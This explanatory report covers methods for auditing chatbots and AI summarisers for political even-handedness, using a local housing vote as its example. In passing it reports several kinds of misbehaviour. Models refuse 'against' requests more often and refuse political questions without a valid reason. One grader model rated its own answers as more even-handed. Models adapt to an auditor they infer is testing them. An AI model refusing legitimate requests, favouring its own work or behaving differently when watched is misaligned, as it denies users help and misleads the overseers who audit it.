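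*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) reprints the grading prompt as adapted for its study of 16 languages. The grader decides whether the model was more willing to help the first side, was more willing to help the second, or treated both alike. The separate refusal score matters because declining both requests counts as treating them alike, so a model that refused everything would be graded as perfectly even-handed.

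Anthropic's first results covered six models.

| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Its own |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Its own |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Its own |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Its own |

Anthropic treats the top four models as similar. It also found that system prompts can change the scores noticeably, so GPT-5's 89% may not reflect what a ChatGPT user would have seen. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, but refusals alone can't explain its score of 66%, so most of its failures must have been answers of unequal quality.

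The score for opposing perspectives is harder to interpret, because a higher score isn't better for every task. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. A resident who asks for a letter opposing the homes may not want a paragraph on their benefits, but that paragraph would be essential if a chatbot were explaining the ballot.

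Later Claude models have scored about the same or slightly higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 scored within about a point of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and that it acknowledged opposing views nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

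On 1,350 pairs, that improvement means about 23 failures instead of 69. The improvement came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to convince the user of a position. A council's chatbot will seldom get either kind, so the gain probably matters less for an adviser than it does on the full test. Comparing scores from different reports is also risky. In June, Anthropic changed how the test handles answers in unusual formats, and the scores of older, unchanged models moved slightly.

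The test has a few other limits, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. It gives every topic equal weight, however much voters care about it, and it covers only one short request and one answer, while real arguments go on for longer. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios, each with four stages of increasing pressure to take a position. On a scale from 0 to 5, the models' commitment to a stance averaged 3.08 when they answered a direct political question and 4.47 during the role play. Responses in the later stages were also more sensitive to small changes in wording. Few residents will role-play with a planning chatbot, but some will argue with it for ten minutes, and a test of first answers can't show what position it will hold by the end.

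### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that scores each answer separately instead of comparing two, so it also works for questions with no natural opposite. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five per topic ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal question contains the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one describes an invasion.

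GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, graded the answers for five kinds of bias. The depot examples are hypothetical.

| Kind of bias | What the grader penalises | Depot example |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's view in political terms | Putting an objector's word "overcrowding" in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Repeating and amplifying the user's stance | Agreeing that the council has betrayed the neighbourhood |
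| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own | "I think the town needs these homes" |
| Asymmetric coverage | Leaving out legitimate views when the user hasn't asked for one side only | Discussing rents but not parking |
| Political refusal | Declining to discuss politics without a valid reason | Refusing to explain the ballot question |

The final score runs from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI says the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. The models showed little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. The most common forms were personal opinions, asymmetric coverage and escalation. OpenAI has since replaced all of these models.

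Charged liberal questions made the models' answers less balanced than charged conservative ones did. That could be a real asymmetry in the models, but the questions differ in more than their political slant. On immigration, the mildly liberal question is why conservatives oppose immigrants crossing the southern border, and the mildly conservative one is what an open border would cost. Because the first is about people's motives and the second is about policy, the questions themselves could account for some of the difference in the answers. Paired Prompts controls for this better, because the two requests in a pair differ mainly in the side they take.

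The two tests also treat inflammatory answers differently. If a chatbot told supporters and objectors with equal enthusiasm that they were right to be angry, it could do well on Paired Prompts, but OpenAI's grader would penalise both answers for escalation. OpenAI's approach seems better for collective decisions, since inflaming both sides equally still does harm.

OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. That total includes responses on nonpolitical subjects, such as recipes and computer code. If, hypothetically, only 1% of responses were political, the rate among those could be almost 1%. A council should look at the rate among political questions, because nearly all the questions its chatbot gets will be political. The test excludes answers that use web search, so it misses any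 bias from the choice of sources.

### The same topic in 16 languages

OpenAI wrote its questions in US English and says that early results show the same kinds of bias in other regions, but the amount of bias could still vary by language. Amayuelas and colleagues tested this with 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics. For each of the 2,464 combinations, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request.

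The researchers then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two argued sides. They used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. For each cell they fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for sorting items into two groups, to separate the embeddings of the "for" passages from those of the "against" passages. Each neutral passage x then received the score

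s(x) = 2σ(x·β) − 1

where β is the set of fitted weights and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A score near +1 means that the passage resembles the model's own case for the position, and a score near −1 means that it resembles the case against. The researchers did this with three embedding models, put the results on a common scale and averaged them. The average over a cell's ten neutral passages is its neutral point.

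A neutral point of zero doesn't prove that a model is impartial. The model wrote both ends of the scale, so it could be halfway between a strong case for and a weak case against. The measure is better suited to testing whether a model takes the same position in different languages, which it often doesn't.

| Source of variation in the neutral point | Share of all variance | Share of systematic variance |
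|---|---|---|
| Language, alone or combined with topic | 7.4% | 62% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% | 26% |
| Model, alone or in any combination | 1.4% | 12% |
| Differences between prompts within a cell | 88.0% | Not counted |

Language accounted for about five times as much of the systematic differences as the choice of model did. Nearly all of the language effect came from particular combinations of language and topic. On public transport, for example, the neutral points in Chinese and Portuguese were 1.2 units apart, in the same direction for all 11 models, but on most other topics the gap between the two languages narrowed or reversed. An operator therefore can't correct for language with a fixed adjustment, and switching to another model is unlikely to help much. If residents use the depot chatbot in three languages, an auditor needs to test it on the depot in all three.

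Some of the language effect may come from translation. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the short phrases that made up the prompts, and the researchers had only one translation per language. They estimated that swapping one of those phrases for a synonym moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, which is more than half the effect of changing the language (0.284) and larger than the effect of changing the model (0.085). Human readers agreed only moderately with the scores. For individual passages, a reader's rating correlated with the score at between 0.31 and 0.37, while two English readers correlated with each other at 0.64. Agreement was better for averages over whole topics, which the researchers used to draw their conclusions.

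The 88% matters more to someone auditing a single chatbot. It comes from differences between the ten prompts in a cell, which varied in genre, angle and wording. Setting the models to produce their most likely text barely reduced it, so random generation isn't the main cause. Averaging over n prompts reduces this noise to 88/n, while the real differences between cells stay at about 12. With ten prompts the noise is 8.8, or 42% of the remaining variation. Getting that share below 10% would take about 66 prompts for each topic and language. If an auditor asks the depot chatbot only three questions, any lean they report will mostly reflect how the questions were worded.

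Amayuelas and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash Preview grade 12,318 pairs of "for" and "against" passages, using their version of Anthropic's prompt. It classified 14.5% of the pairs as asymmetric, and these favoured the "for" side 11.5 times as often as the "against" side. Gender, immigration and climate change had the lowest shares of even-handed pairs, at 60–75%, and every model did worse on those three topics. Models also refused "against" requests 2.86 times as often as "for" requests, and hedged more in the "against" passages they did write.

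The apparent bias may have other causes, because the paired requests weren't always equally reasonable. Models had to argue for and against "environmental policies" under the heading of climate change, and for and against "democratic governance". Some requests were for news articles, and a model may add caveats to one against climate policy to keep it accurate. Most people would also forgive some hesitation about a case against democracy. The study can't separate these reasons from political favour, but its pattern across topics still helps an auditor decide where to read the answers in full.

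### How reliable the grader is

Anthropic checked Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades against those of two other models. When grading individual pairs for even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time and with GPT-5 92% of the time. Human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time in a similar exercise. Anthropic concludes that models grade more consistently than people.

High agreement is easier to reach when nearly everything passes. The six models in the original test averaged 89.5%. Two graders who each passed 89.5% of pairs at random would agree 81% of the time (0.895² + 0.105² = 0.81). By this rough estimate, 92% is a little more than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Statisticians call this fraction Cohen's kappa. Amayuelas and colleagues compared three graders on the same pairs and found kappas of 0.20, 0.28 and 0.61, which are mostly poor.

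The graders also differed in strictness. On the same 2,419 pairs, Gemini 3 Flash Preview rated 85.9% even-handed and GPT-5.4 mini rated 97.2%. The researchers read 12 of the pairs that Gemini rated imbalanced and GPT did not, and agreed with Gemini's rating on 11. In some, the tested model had listed the arguments against a position and then rebutted each one. GPT seems to have passed these pairs because both answers contained substantial text.

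GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI grader, was lenient in much the same way. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* examines in its appendix why GPT-5 and Claude graded differently, most of all over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair when one answer said only that the issue was complex and people had different views. It also passed some pairs in which one side got a clearer and better-supported argument.

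The grading prompt may be partly to blame. In the version that Amayuelas and colleagues reprint, the grader is instructed to consider evidence and persuasiveness, but the three options it must choose from describe only whether the model helped or declined. A grader that follows the options literally will pass a strong essay paired with a weak one, while a grader that gives more weight to the instructions will fail the pair. An auditor could easily remove this ambiguity by asking for separate grades for willingness and quality.

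Some graders favour their own answers. Cohere's Command A rated its own answers 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other two graders did. It also seems to have applied the refusal scale in reverse. Gemini and GPT showed almost no favouritism, so self-grading isn't always a problem, but an auditor has to check for this bias each time.

Graders can agree closely and still be wrong. In PoliticsBench, three models from different companies placed answers on a scale from −100 for the right to +100 for the left. Khetan and Khetan gave them three control answers. The left-leaning one averaged +50, the right-leaning one −62 and the balanced one +15.5, and the graders differed very little on the balanced one. Seven of the eight models tested had scores that averaged about +30. If the graders' zero point is off by 15, about half of that apparent lean comes from the graders. This correction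 is rough because the study used only one balanced answer, which might itself have leaned slightly left. Still, any test that reports a lean should include a few answers that people from both camps have already accepted as balanced.

### What this means for a pass mark

Suppose a council requires a score of at least 95% on a paired test, and two chatbots score 94% and 97%. If each pair is an independent pass or fail, the standard error of a score p from n pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,350 pairs, the standard error is 0.65 percentage points for the first chatbot, 0.46 for the second, and 0.80 for the difference between them. The three-point gap is nearly four standard errors, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce it.

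But pairs on the same topic aren't independent. A model that treats the two sides of immigration unequally in an essay will probably do so in a story too. With nine pairs per topic and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 8ρ. If ρ is 0.1, the gap shrinks to 2.8 standard errors, and once ρ passes about a third, it drops below two, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Comparing the chatbots pair by pair is a partial remedy. Both answer the same requests, so the comparison removes some of the variation that comes from hard topics.

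Changing the grader affects the score far more than any of this. The two graders in the language study differed by 11.3 points on identical answers, and testing more pairs would not have narrowed that difference. With a pass mark of 90%, the same answers would pass under one grader and fail under the other. Scores from different tests are no more comparable. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 81% in the language study, while other Claude models scored in the mid-90s on Anthropic's own test. The models, prompts, graders and system prompts all differed, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the model.

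A percentage therefore works as a pass mark only if the rule also fixes the questions, the grader and its version, the grading prompt and the system prompt. Otherwise a vendor could pass by choosing a lenient grader. The fixed grader will need replacing when its developer withdraws it, so a sensible precaution is to keep a few hundred pairs that people from both camps have graded, and to test every new grader on them before trusting its scores. An auditor could also set the mark relative to well-written reference answers. OpenAI found that even its own reference answers didn't get a perfect score, so a rule requiring one would have failed them.

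An average can also hide where the failures are. A score of 95% on 1,350 pairs leaves about 67 failures. They could be scattered across the topics, or seven topics could fail almost completely, which would be a serious problem for a town voting on one of the seven. A minimum score for each topic would catch this, but nine pairs per topic are too few for that, since each pair moves the topic's score by 11 points. The direction of the failures matters too. The chatbot is biased if all the failures favour the developer, but probably just erratic if they split evenly. The grader already records which side got more help, so reporting the direction requires no extra grading.

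For the depot vote, the council would do better to write its own pairs about the homes than to rely on national scores. With 100 pairs, a score of 95% is accurate to within about four points. That is enough to detect a chatbot as uneven as Llama 4 was, but reliably telling 94% from 97% would take about 750 independent pairs for each chatbot, which a small council probably shouldn't attempt. The council can instead check whether the chatbot fails badly, then have supporters and objectors read the failures together.

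### Questionnaires and parliamentary votes

Many earlier studies gave models political questionnaires written for people. The best known is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements, such as the claim that it is foolish to be proud of one's country of birth. The model picks one of four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and its answers place it on an economic axis and a social axis, each running from −10 to +10. The test is easy to run, and the results are easy to plot.

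Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the political questionnaire to eight fairly small open models in 14 languages. They varied the instructions, the order and format of the answers, and other details across 300 set-ups. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, as in earlier studies, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected the result. Letting a model explain its reasoning before it chose an option also changed its position. Published scores from different set-ups could therefore differ for reasons unrelated to politics.

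The researchers also worked out the test's hidden scoring rules by submitting 372 sets of random answers. Only 18 statements affect the economic axis, while 43 affect the social axis and one affects neither. Each economic answer therefore has a large effect on the score, and random answering gives economic scores with a standard deviation of about two points. Random answers average out at the exact centre, so a small model that barely understands the statements can score as a moderate, and the smallest models in the study did score near the centre. An auditor who uses a questionnaire should check whether the model answers consistently before calling it centrist.

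A deeper weakness is that residents ask a chatbot what the plan would do, not whether it agrees with 62 statements. A model might agree with a statement about public housing and still explain both sides of the depot vote well. Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that models adapt to the auditor they infer suggests that a questionnaire may also bring out behaviour that ordinary users never see.

Parliamentary votes provide a larger and more realistic set of questions. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, collected 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They removed the persuasive preambles, told each model to vote for or against the remaining text, and compared its votes with those of the parties. They also placed models and parties on the same ideological map, using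 experts' ratings of the parties. The models came out centre-left or centrist in all three countries and agreed least with right-wing parties such as the Dutch PVV, Norway's Progress Party and Spain's Vox.

The researchers used every motion from the period, so they can't be accused of picking statements to suit themselves. But this approach forces the model to make a choice that a good adviser would decline to make, and the Dutch and Norwegian tests didn't even let it abstain. The models were also old and mostly small, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

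Agreement with a party can also be a misleading measure of political leaning. If left-wing parties vote for most motions, a model that tends to answer "for" would agree with the left far more than with the right, even if it had no political leaning. In the Spanish results, the models fall almost on a straight line across the map, which could mean that they differ mainly in how strongly they tend to answer "for". Comparing each model with a hypothetical one that always votes "for" would help settle this.

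The study's most useful test for an auditor is the one in which Chen and colleagues attributed the same motion to different parties. If a model supports 60 of 100 motions with no party named, and 52 of the same 100 when the prompt attributes them to the PVV, its bias score for that party is −8. Most models became less supportive when the prompt named a right-wing party, and GPT-4o mini did so in all three countries. The text of the motions stayed the same, so their content can't explain the change. An auditor could run this test for the depot vote by attributing one argument about traffic to the council, the developer and a residents' group in turn. If the chatbot rates the argument as more convincing when it is attributed to the council, it has a bias towards the council that essays for and against the homes might not reveal.

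### Questions with a right answer

Paired tests work best when there are two sides, but elections often have many. The chatbots that the Dutch data protection authority found to favour two parties might still have given a left-wing user and a right-wing user equally detailed and friendly advice. They could therefore have scored perfectly on a paired test while putting the other parties at a disadvantage. Comparing every party with every other would catch this, but the 15 Dutch parties in Chen and colleagues' data would need 105 pairings per question.

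The authority avoided this by using online voting guides as a reference. The method suits an adviser because it tests the task that worries people most, recommending a party. Its weakness is that the guides' makers chose the statements and decided how to weigh them, so a chatbot could disagree with a guide for a good reason. Such disagreement is unlikely to explain so strong a pull towards two parties. How often a party should come first still depends on the mix of users in the test, so an auditor who repeats the test should give each party's supporters a known share of the questions.

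Facts about voting don't have this problem, because the election office can confirm the right answer. Even-handedness scores leave such facts out, and developers' election tests can too. Anthropic's April 2026 report describes a test of 300 harmful election requests, such as attempts to create misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. Opus 4.7 declined the harmful requests and helped with the legitimate ones every time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. These scores don't measure whether the information the models gave was right.

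Anthropic also tested whether the models searched the web when asked more than 600 questions about the midterms. Opus 4.7 did so 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 95% of the time. Searching makes a current answer more likely, but a model can still find and repeat last year's deadline. In October 2026, outside testers checked voting-logistics answers from seven AI platforms and found that 5.9% could have misled a voter. A chatbot that does well on political balance and election policy can therefore still give voters wrong information, such as the wrong polling place.

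For the depot vote, the council could list the facts residents need, such as the date, the deadline for postal votes, who can vote and where. An auditor would then ask about each one in several wordings and in every language residents use, and compare the answers with the list. The auditor should count wrong answers, outdated answers and refusals separately, because a refusal at least prompts a resident to look elsewhere. Even if a chatbot gets 300 independent questions right, its true error rate could be as high as 1%, which would mean 200 wrong answers if 20,000 residents ask one question each.

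## Checking whether AI summaries and mediators represent everyone fairly

Matched questions from opposing sides are of little use for testing an AI mediator, because a mediator takes in everyone's opinions at once and writes a single text. That text can favour one side even if every sentence is accurate and none states an opinion.

### How a summary can take sides

Suppose 1,000 residents answer the depot consultation and an AI system writes a two-page summary for the council. The summary could omit the 60 people who mentioned flooding. It could treat "build fewer homes" and "build nothing" as the same view. It could put the benefits of the homes on the first page and the objections on the second, where a councillor may not read them. Or it could reword "the council has already made up its mind" as "some residents would welcome further engagement".

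Common automatic measures of summary quality are bad at detecting when a summary misrepresents or omits a speaker. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) give the example of three invented speakers, John, Paul and Ringo, who disagree about spending money on doughnuts. They scored several summaries of the debate with BERTScore, a standard measure of how closely two texts match in meaning. A faithful summary scored 0.79. Swapping John's and Paul's positions lowered the score to 0.72, and leaving Ringo out lowered it to 0.71, but a correct paraphrase scored 0.62. An auditor who trusted the score would prefer a summary that reversed two people's positions to one that reported them correctly in different words.

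### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafts a statement for a group to approve. Tessler and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on that member's paragraph.
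4. A ranked-choice voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The best few drafts go to the members, who rank them for real.
5. Members write critiques of the winning statement, and the machine uses them to draft and select revised versions.
6. Members rank the revisions, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. When Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, they found that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 did the most to produce statements that people endorsed. But members never see most of the drafts, because a model has already voted on them in the members' place.

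In the experiments, participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of people playing the role of mediator, and thought them more impartial. Zaghouani (2026) reports in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* that more than 5,700 people took part and just over 56% preferred the AI's statements. That lead is modest, but the machine took seconds to write a statement while the human mediators took minutes. Groups also ended up less divided than they started, and a demographically representative British sample gave similar results. However, the groups had at most five members, so the experiments provide little evidence of how the machine would perform in a whole town.

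Tessler and colleagues also measured how much weight the statements gave to majority and minority views. After the first round, the weights were roughly proportional to the number of people on each side. After the critiques, the statements gave minority views more than their share, perhaps because people who dislike a draft have more to say about it. This extra weight is a fault if the council has defined impartiality as giving views space in proportion to their support, but it could be an improvement if the goal is for both camps to approve equally. The measure is also imperfect, since a good compromise may not closely resemble anything that anyone wrote.

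An auditor could look for unfairness at several points in the process. The only check on the drafts was that no two were identical, and a view missing from all 32 can't win. The predictions of how members would rank the drafts may also be less accurate for some people, such as those who write in non-standard English. Tessler and colleagues compare this to giving some voters a confusing ballot. This is fairly easy to test. Members rank some of the drafts themselves, so an auditor can compare the real rankings with the predicted ones for each group of people. Tessler and colleagues also suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions about them.

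Dividing a large group into smaller ones can also cause a minority view to be lost. To handle 1,000 residents, Tessler and colleagues propose 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, then among the ten clusters. Suppose 100 residents share a minority view, with one at each table. If each table's statement leaves out the lone dissenter's view, an opinion held by a tenth of the town disappears in the first round. Anyone could still read the tables' statements to find out where a view was dropped.

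### Should a mediator aim for consensus?

The machine selects statements that it predicts people will endorse, and several critics object to that aim. Zaghouani reports Volpe's argument that Habermas himself never wanted deliberation steered towards consensus. Oleart and Palomo Hernández worry that such tools take the politics out of political disputes. People may endorse a statement because it omits whatever they disagree about. In the depot consultation, nearly everyone might approve "The town needs more homes and should keep its character", but the council would learn nothing from that about whether to build 300 homes.

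Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground means whatever people will accept for the purposes of a discussion, which can include a clear account of their disagreement. For example, a statement could say that the group agrees on X and disagrees on Y. Each statement is also only a proposal that people can reject, and participants almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

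This reply shows that the machine could write a useful statement of disagreement. But that statement would still have to beat blander drafts in the simulated election, and the voting rule does not reward drafts for naming a dispute. Tessler and colleagues themselves warn that optimising for endorsement in large groups might produce short statements with little substance. The critics therefore seem right that endorsement alone is not a sufficient target, although an operator can add other requirements.

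Zaghouani proposes that every draft include at least one minority critique and a line naming the unresolved conflicts. The system would also record which contributions probably influenced each clause. It would check these links by removing a contribution, rewriting the clause and comparing the two versions. An auditor could run the same test on the depot summary by deleting the 60 replies about flooding. If the summary stays the same, those replies had no effect on it. The auditor should also regenerate the summary several times with nothing deleted, to measure how much it varies by chance. Zaghouani's framework is a design with no results yet.

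### DeliberationBank and its trained judge

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests whether summaries represent the individuals whose opinions they summarize. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, contains 3,000 opinions written by Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about topics such as tariffs, tipping and refugee policy. Five models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their view, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and how much they would approve of policymakers using it.

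The researchers used most of these ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge. Given a question, one person's opinion and a summary, it predicts how that person would rate the summary. On opinions that were not in its training data, its predictions had correlations of 0.38 to 0.49 with people's actual ratings across the four criteria. The correlations for GPT-5, given five examples, were 0.13 to 0.37. DeliberationJudge therefore predicts ratings better than GPT-5, but its predictions for any one person are still rough.

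The judge also does much worse on new subjects. On two questions outside the original ten, about phones in schools and flexible working, the correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.23. A council would therefore have to collect ratings from residents before using the judge on the depot consultation, and once it had those ratings it might not need the judge.

The researchers used DeliberationJudge to compare 18 models. GPT-5 mini had the highest average score, 0.622 out of 1, and the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had the lowest, 0.550. One step on the five-point rating scale equals 0.125 on the judge's scale, so the best and worst models differed by a little more than half a step. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

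To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives, and asked people whether their view differed from most Americans'. Every model's summaries represented the self-described minority less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to pick out opinions that were unusual for their group, and these scored lower too on all ten original questions. The gap was similar for every model and averaged 0.036, compared with 0.001 for opinions chosen at random.

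The effect is consistent but small, since a gap of 0.036 is less than a third of a step on the rating scale. Some of the gap may be fair, because a summary that gives views space in proportion to their support will represent rare views less fully. One of the "minority" opinions, for example, came from someone who uses AI to help brew kombucha. The judge could also be causing part of the gap if it gives lower scores to opinions unlike those it was trained on. The groups identified by the two ways of finding minorities overlapped by less than 10%. Before testing for this kind of bias, an auditor should decide which minorities matter for the decision, then ask some of their members directly whether the summary represents them.

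### Who gets lost in a parliamentary debate

Cunningham and colleagues looked for the same kind of unfairness in summaries of 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, which contained 1,242 speeches. Five models summarised each debate in several ways, producing 2,000 summaries. A separate model read only the summary and tried to reconstruct what each speaker had argued. If the reconstruction matched the original speech, the summary had represented that speaker well. Three experts checked reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96% accurate.

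This method is better than scoring the whole summary at once because it gives a low score to any speaker who was left out or credited with someone else's position. It showed that speaking order had a large effect. The Claude models favoured people who spoke early, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3, two small open models, favoured those who spoke late and often left out the middle of the debate entirely. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not fix this.

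What did help was breaking up the task. In the most elaborate version, the model first summarises each speech separately under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position and proposals. It then combines all the positions, all the proposals and so on, and finally merges these into one summary. Putting three points in the debate into the equations that Cunningham and colleagues fitted to their results gives these scores:

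| Model | Ordinary summary: first / middle / last speaker | Step-by-step summary: first / middle / last speaker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.44 / 0.47 / 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 / 0.17 / 0.22 | 0.38 / 0.26 / 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 / 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.26 / 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 / 0.08 / 0.19 | 0.15 / 0.15 / 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.10 / 0.09 / 0.09 |

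The step-by-step method treated speakers more equally, but in the Claude models this was partly because it represented the first speakers less well. The choice of model mattered more than the method. GPT-5's ordinary summaries represented the middle speaker better than any other model's step-by-step summaries did.

DeliberationBank also tested for an order effect in two models' summaries of up to 1,000 comments and found none. The two results may well be compatible. In a public consultation many people make the same point, so a model can skip a comment in the middle and still represent its author through someone else's, whereas in a parliament the summary has to connect each argument with the person who made it. An auditor can find out whether a particular tool has an order effect by shuffling the replies and running it again. If flooding appears in the list of themes only when the replies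 about it come first, the tool has an order problem.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that the summaries were less faithful to speakers of languages with less text online, even when the models worked from official English translations. The translations or the multilingual scoring model may explain some of this gap. The Claude models represented left-of-centre parties better than others, as did Phi-4 once the step-by-step method had reduced its order problem. The difference was mainly in how much of the parties' speeches the summaries included, with less sign that the models misreported anyone. But the comparison adjusted only for speaking order, so differences in the length or style of the speeches could explain part of it.

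### Justified representation

These studies measure average gaps but don't establish how large a gap is acceptable. Voting theory has a pass mark called justified representation. Suppose a summary consists of k statements chosen on behalf of n people. It passes if, in every group of at least n/k people who all approve of some common statement, at least one person approves of something in the summary. With 100 people and five statements, n/k is 20. Any 20 people who agree on a statement are a fifth of the 100, so they deserve a fifth of the summary.

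Now suppose the council asks 100 residents about the depot and picks the five statements with the most approvals.

| Residents | Statements they approve of | Included among the five most popular | Included in a fairer selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 who want the 300 homes | Five different arguments for the homes | All five | Three |
| 20 who want 150 homes | "Build half as many" | None | "Build half as many" |
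| 20 who want to keep the depot | "The town still needs a bus depot" | None | "The town still needs a bus depot" |

The popular selection fails because 20 people agree that the town should build half as many homes, but none of them approves of anything in the summary. The fairer selection passes. Every statement in the popular selection may be true and politely worded, so a test for biased language would not detect the problem.

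Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, tested the justified representation rule on comments about campus protests from Remesh, a platform where people vote on each other's statements. They selected eight comments for each of ten questions. When they chose the most popular comments, 18% of participants approved of none of them, and adding the rule cut this to 5%. When they chose comments that had approval from left, centre and right, 15% approved of none, and the rule cut this to 4%. Broad approval across political camps therefore does not guarantee that every large group is represented. Comments selected under the rule were only about 5% less popular on average. However, each participant had voted on only a few comments, and a model filled in the remaining votes.

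The rule is weak in theory because it counts a whole group as represented if one member approves of a selected statement. For example, 24 of the 100 residents could approve of all five selected statements while the other 76, who approve of none, form four groups of 19, each with its own view. The summary would pass because no unrepresented group with a shared view reaches 20 people. Revel and colleagues note that the usual selection algorithms don't produce such extreme results, but an auditor should still report the share of people who approve of none of the selected statements.

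Justified representation also doesn't stop a summary from making a minority look larger than it is. Suppose 80 residents support the homes and 20 oppose them. A summary with one statement in favour and four against would pass, because everyone approves of at least one statement. But a councillor who read it would think the town opposed the plan.

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, introduced balanced justified representation to deal with this. Their rule requires that each resident can be assigned to one statement, with 20 residents per statement, so that no group of 20 has a shared complaint. A group has a complaint if all its members would rate some statement at or above a certain level, but each rates their assigned statement below that level. The lopsided summary fails this test because its one favourable statement can take only 20 of the 80 supporters, which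 leaves the other 60 assigned to statements they dislike. To pass, it needs four statements in favour and one against.

All four favourable statements could still make the same point about rents. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) therefore add a rule that replaces a redundant statement with a different one if the summary stays balanced. They compared selection methods on Remesh data and found that none was best on every measure, but theirs offered the best compromise between representation and variety for summaries of up to about five statements.

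### What generative social choice guarantees

The methods so far choose among statements that people have submitted. Fish and colleagues let a language model write new ones, an approach they call generative social choice. It relies on the model to predict how a given person would rate a given statement and to write the statement that a group of a given size would like best.

For 100 residents and five statements, the procedure first asks the model for the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the residents would be as high as possible. It adds this statement to the summary, assigns the 20 residents who like it most to it, and sets them aside. It then repeats this with the remaining 80 residents, then 60, 40 and 20.

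If the model does both tasks perfectly, the result always satisfies balanced justified representation. Suppose 20 residents had a shared complaint, meaning that they would all have rated some other statement at least "very well" and each rated the statement they were assigned lower than that. When the procedure set aside the first of them, all 20 were still available, so the model could have written the statement they wanted. It must therefore have found a statement that at least 20 people rated "very well" or higher, and the procedure set aside the 20 who liked it most. The first member of the group was among them and so rated their assigned statement at least "very well", which contradicts the complaint. The argument covers every statement that anyone could write, including ones nobody has thought of.

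The model has to consider enough people at once. Fish and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee representation in every case if the model can draft for no more than 16 of the 100 residents at a time. But their proof uses artificial cases in which every small group has its own favourite statement. When opinions are more structured, a random sample is enough, and the sample size needed doesn't grow with the population.

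Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o to write five statements based on the views of 100 Americans about abortion. The model's predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Even so, after the researchers matched a new sample of 100 people to the statements in equal groups, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

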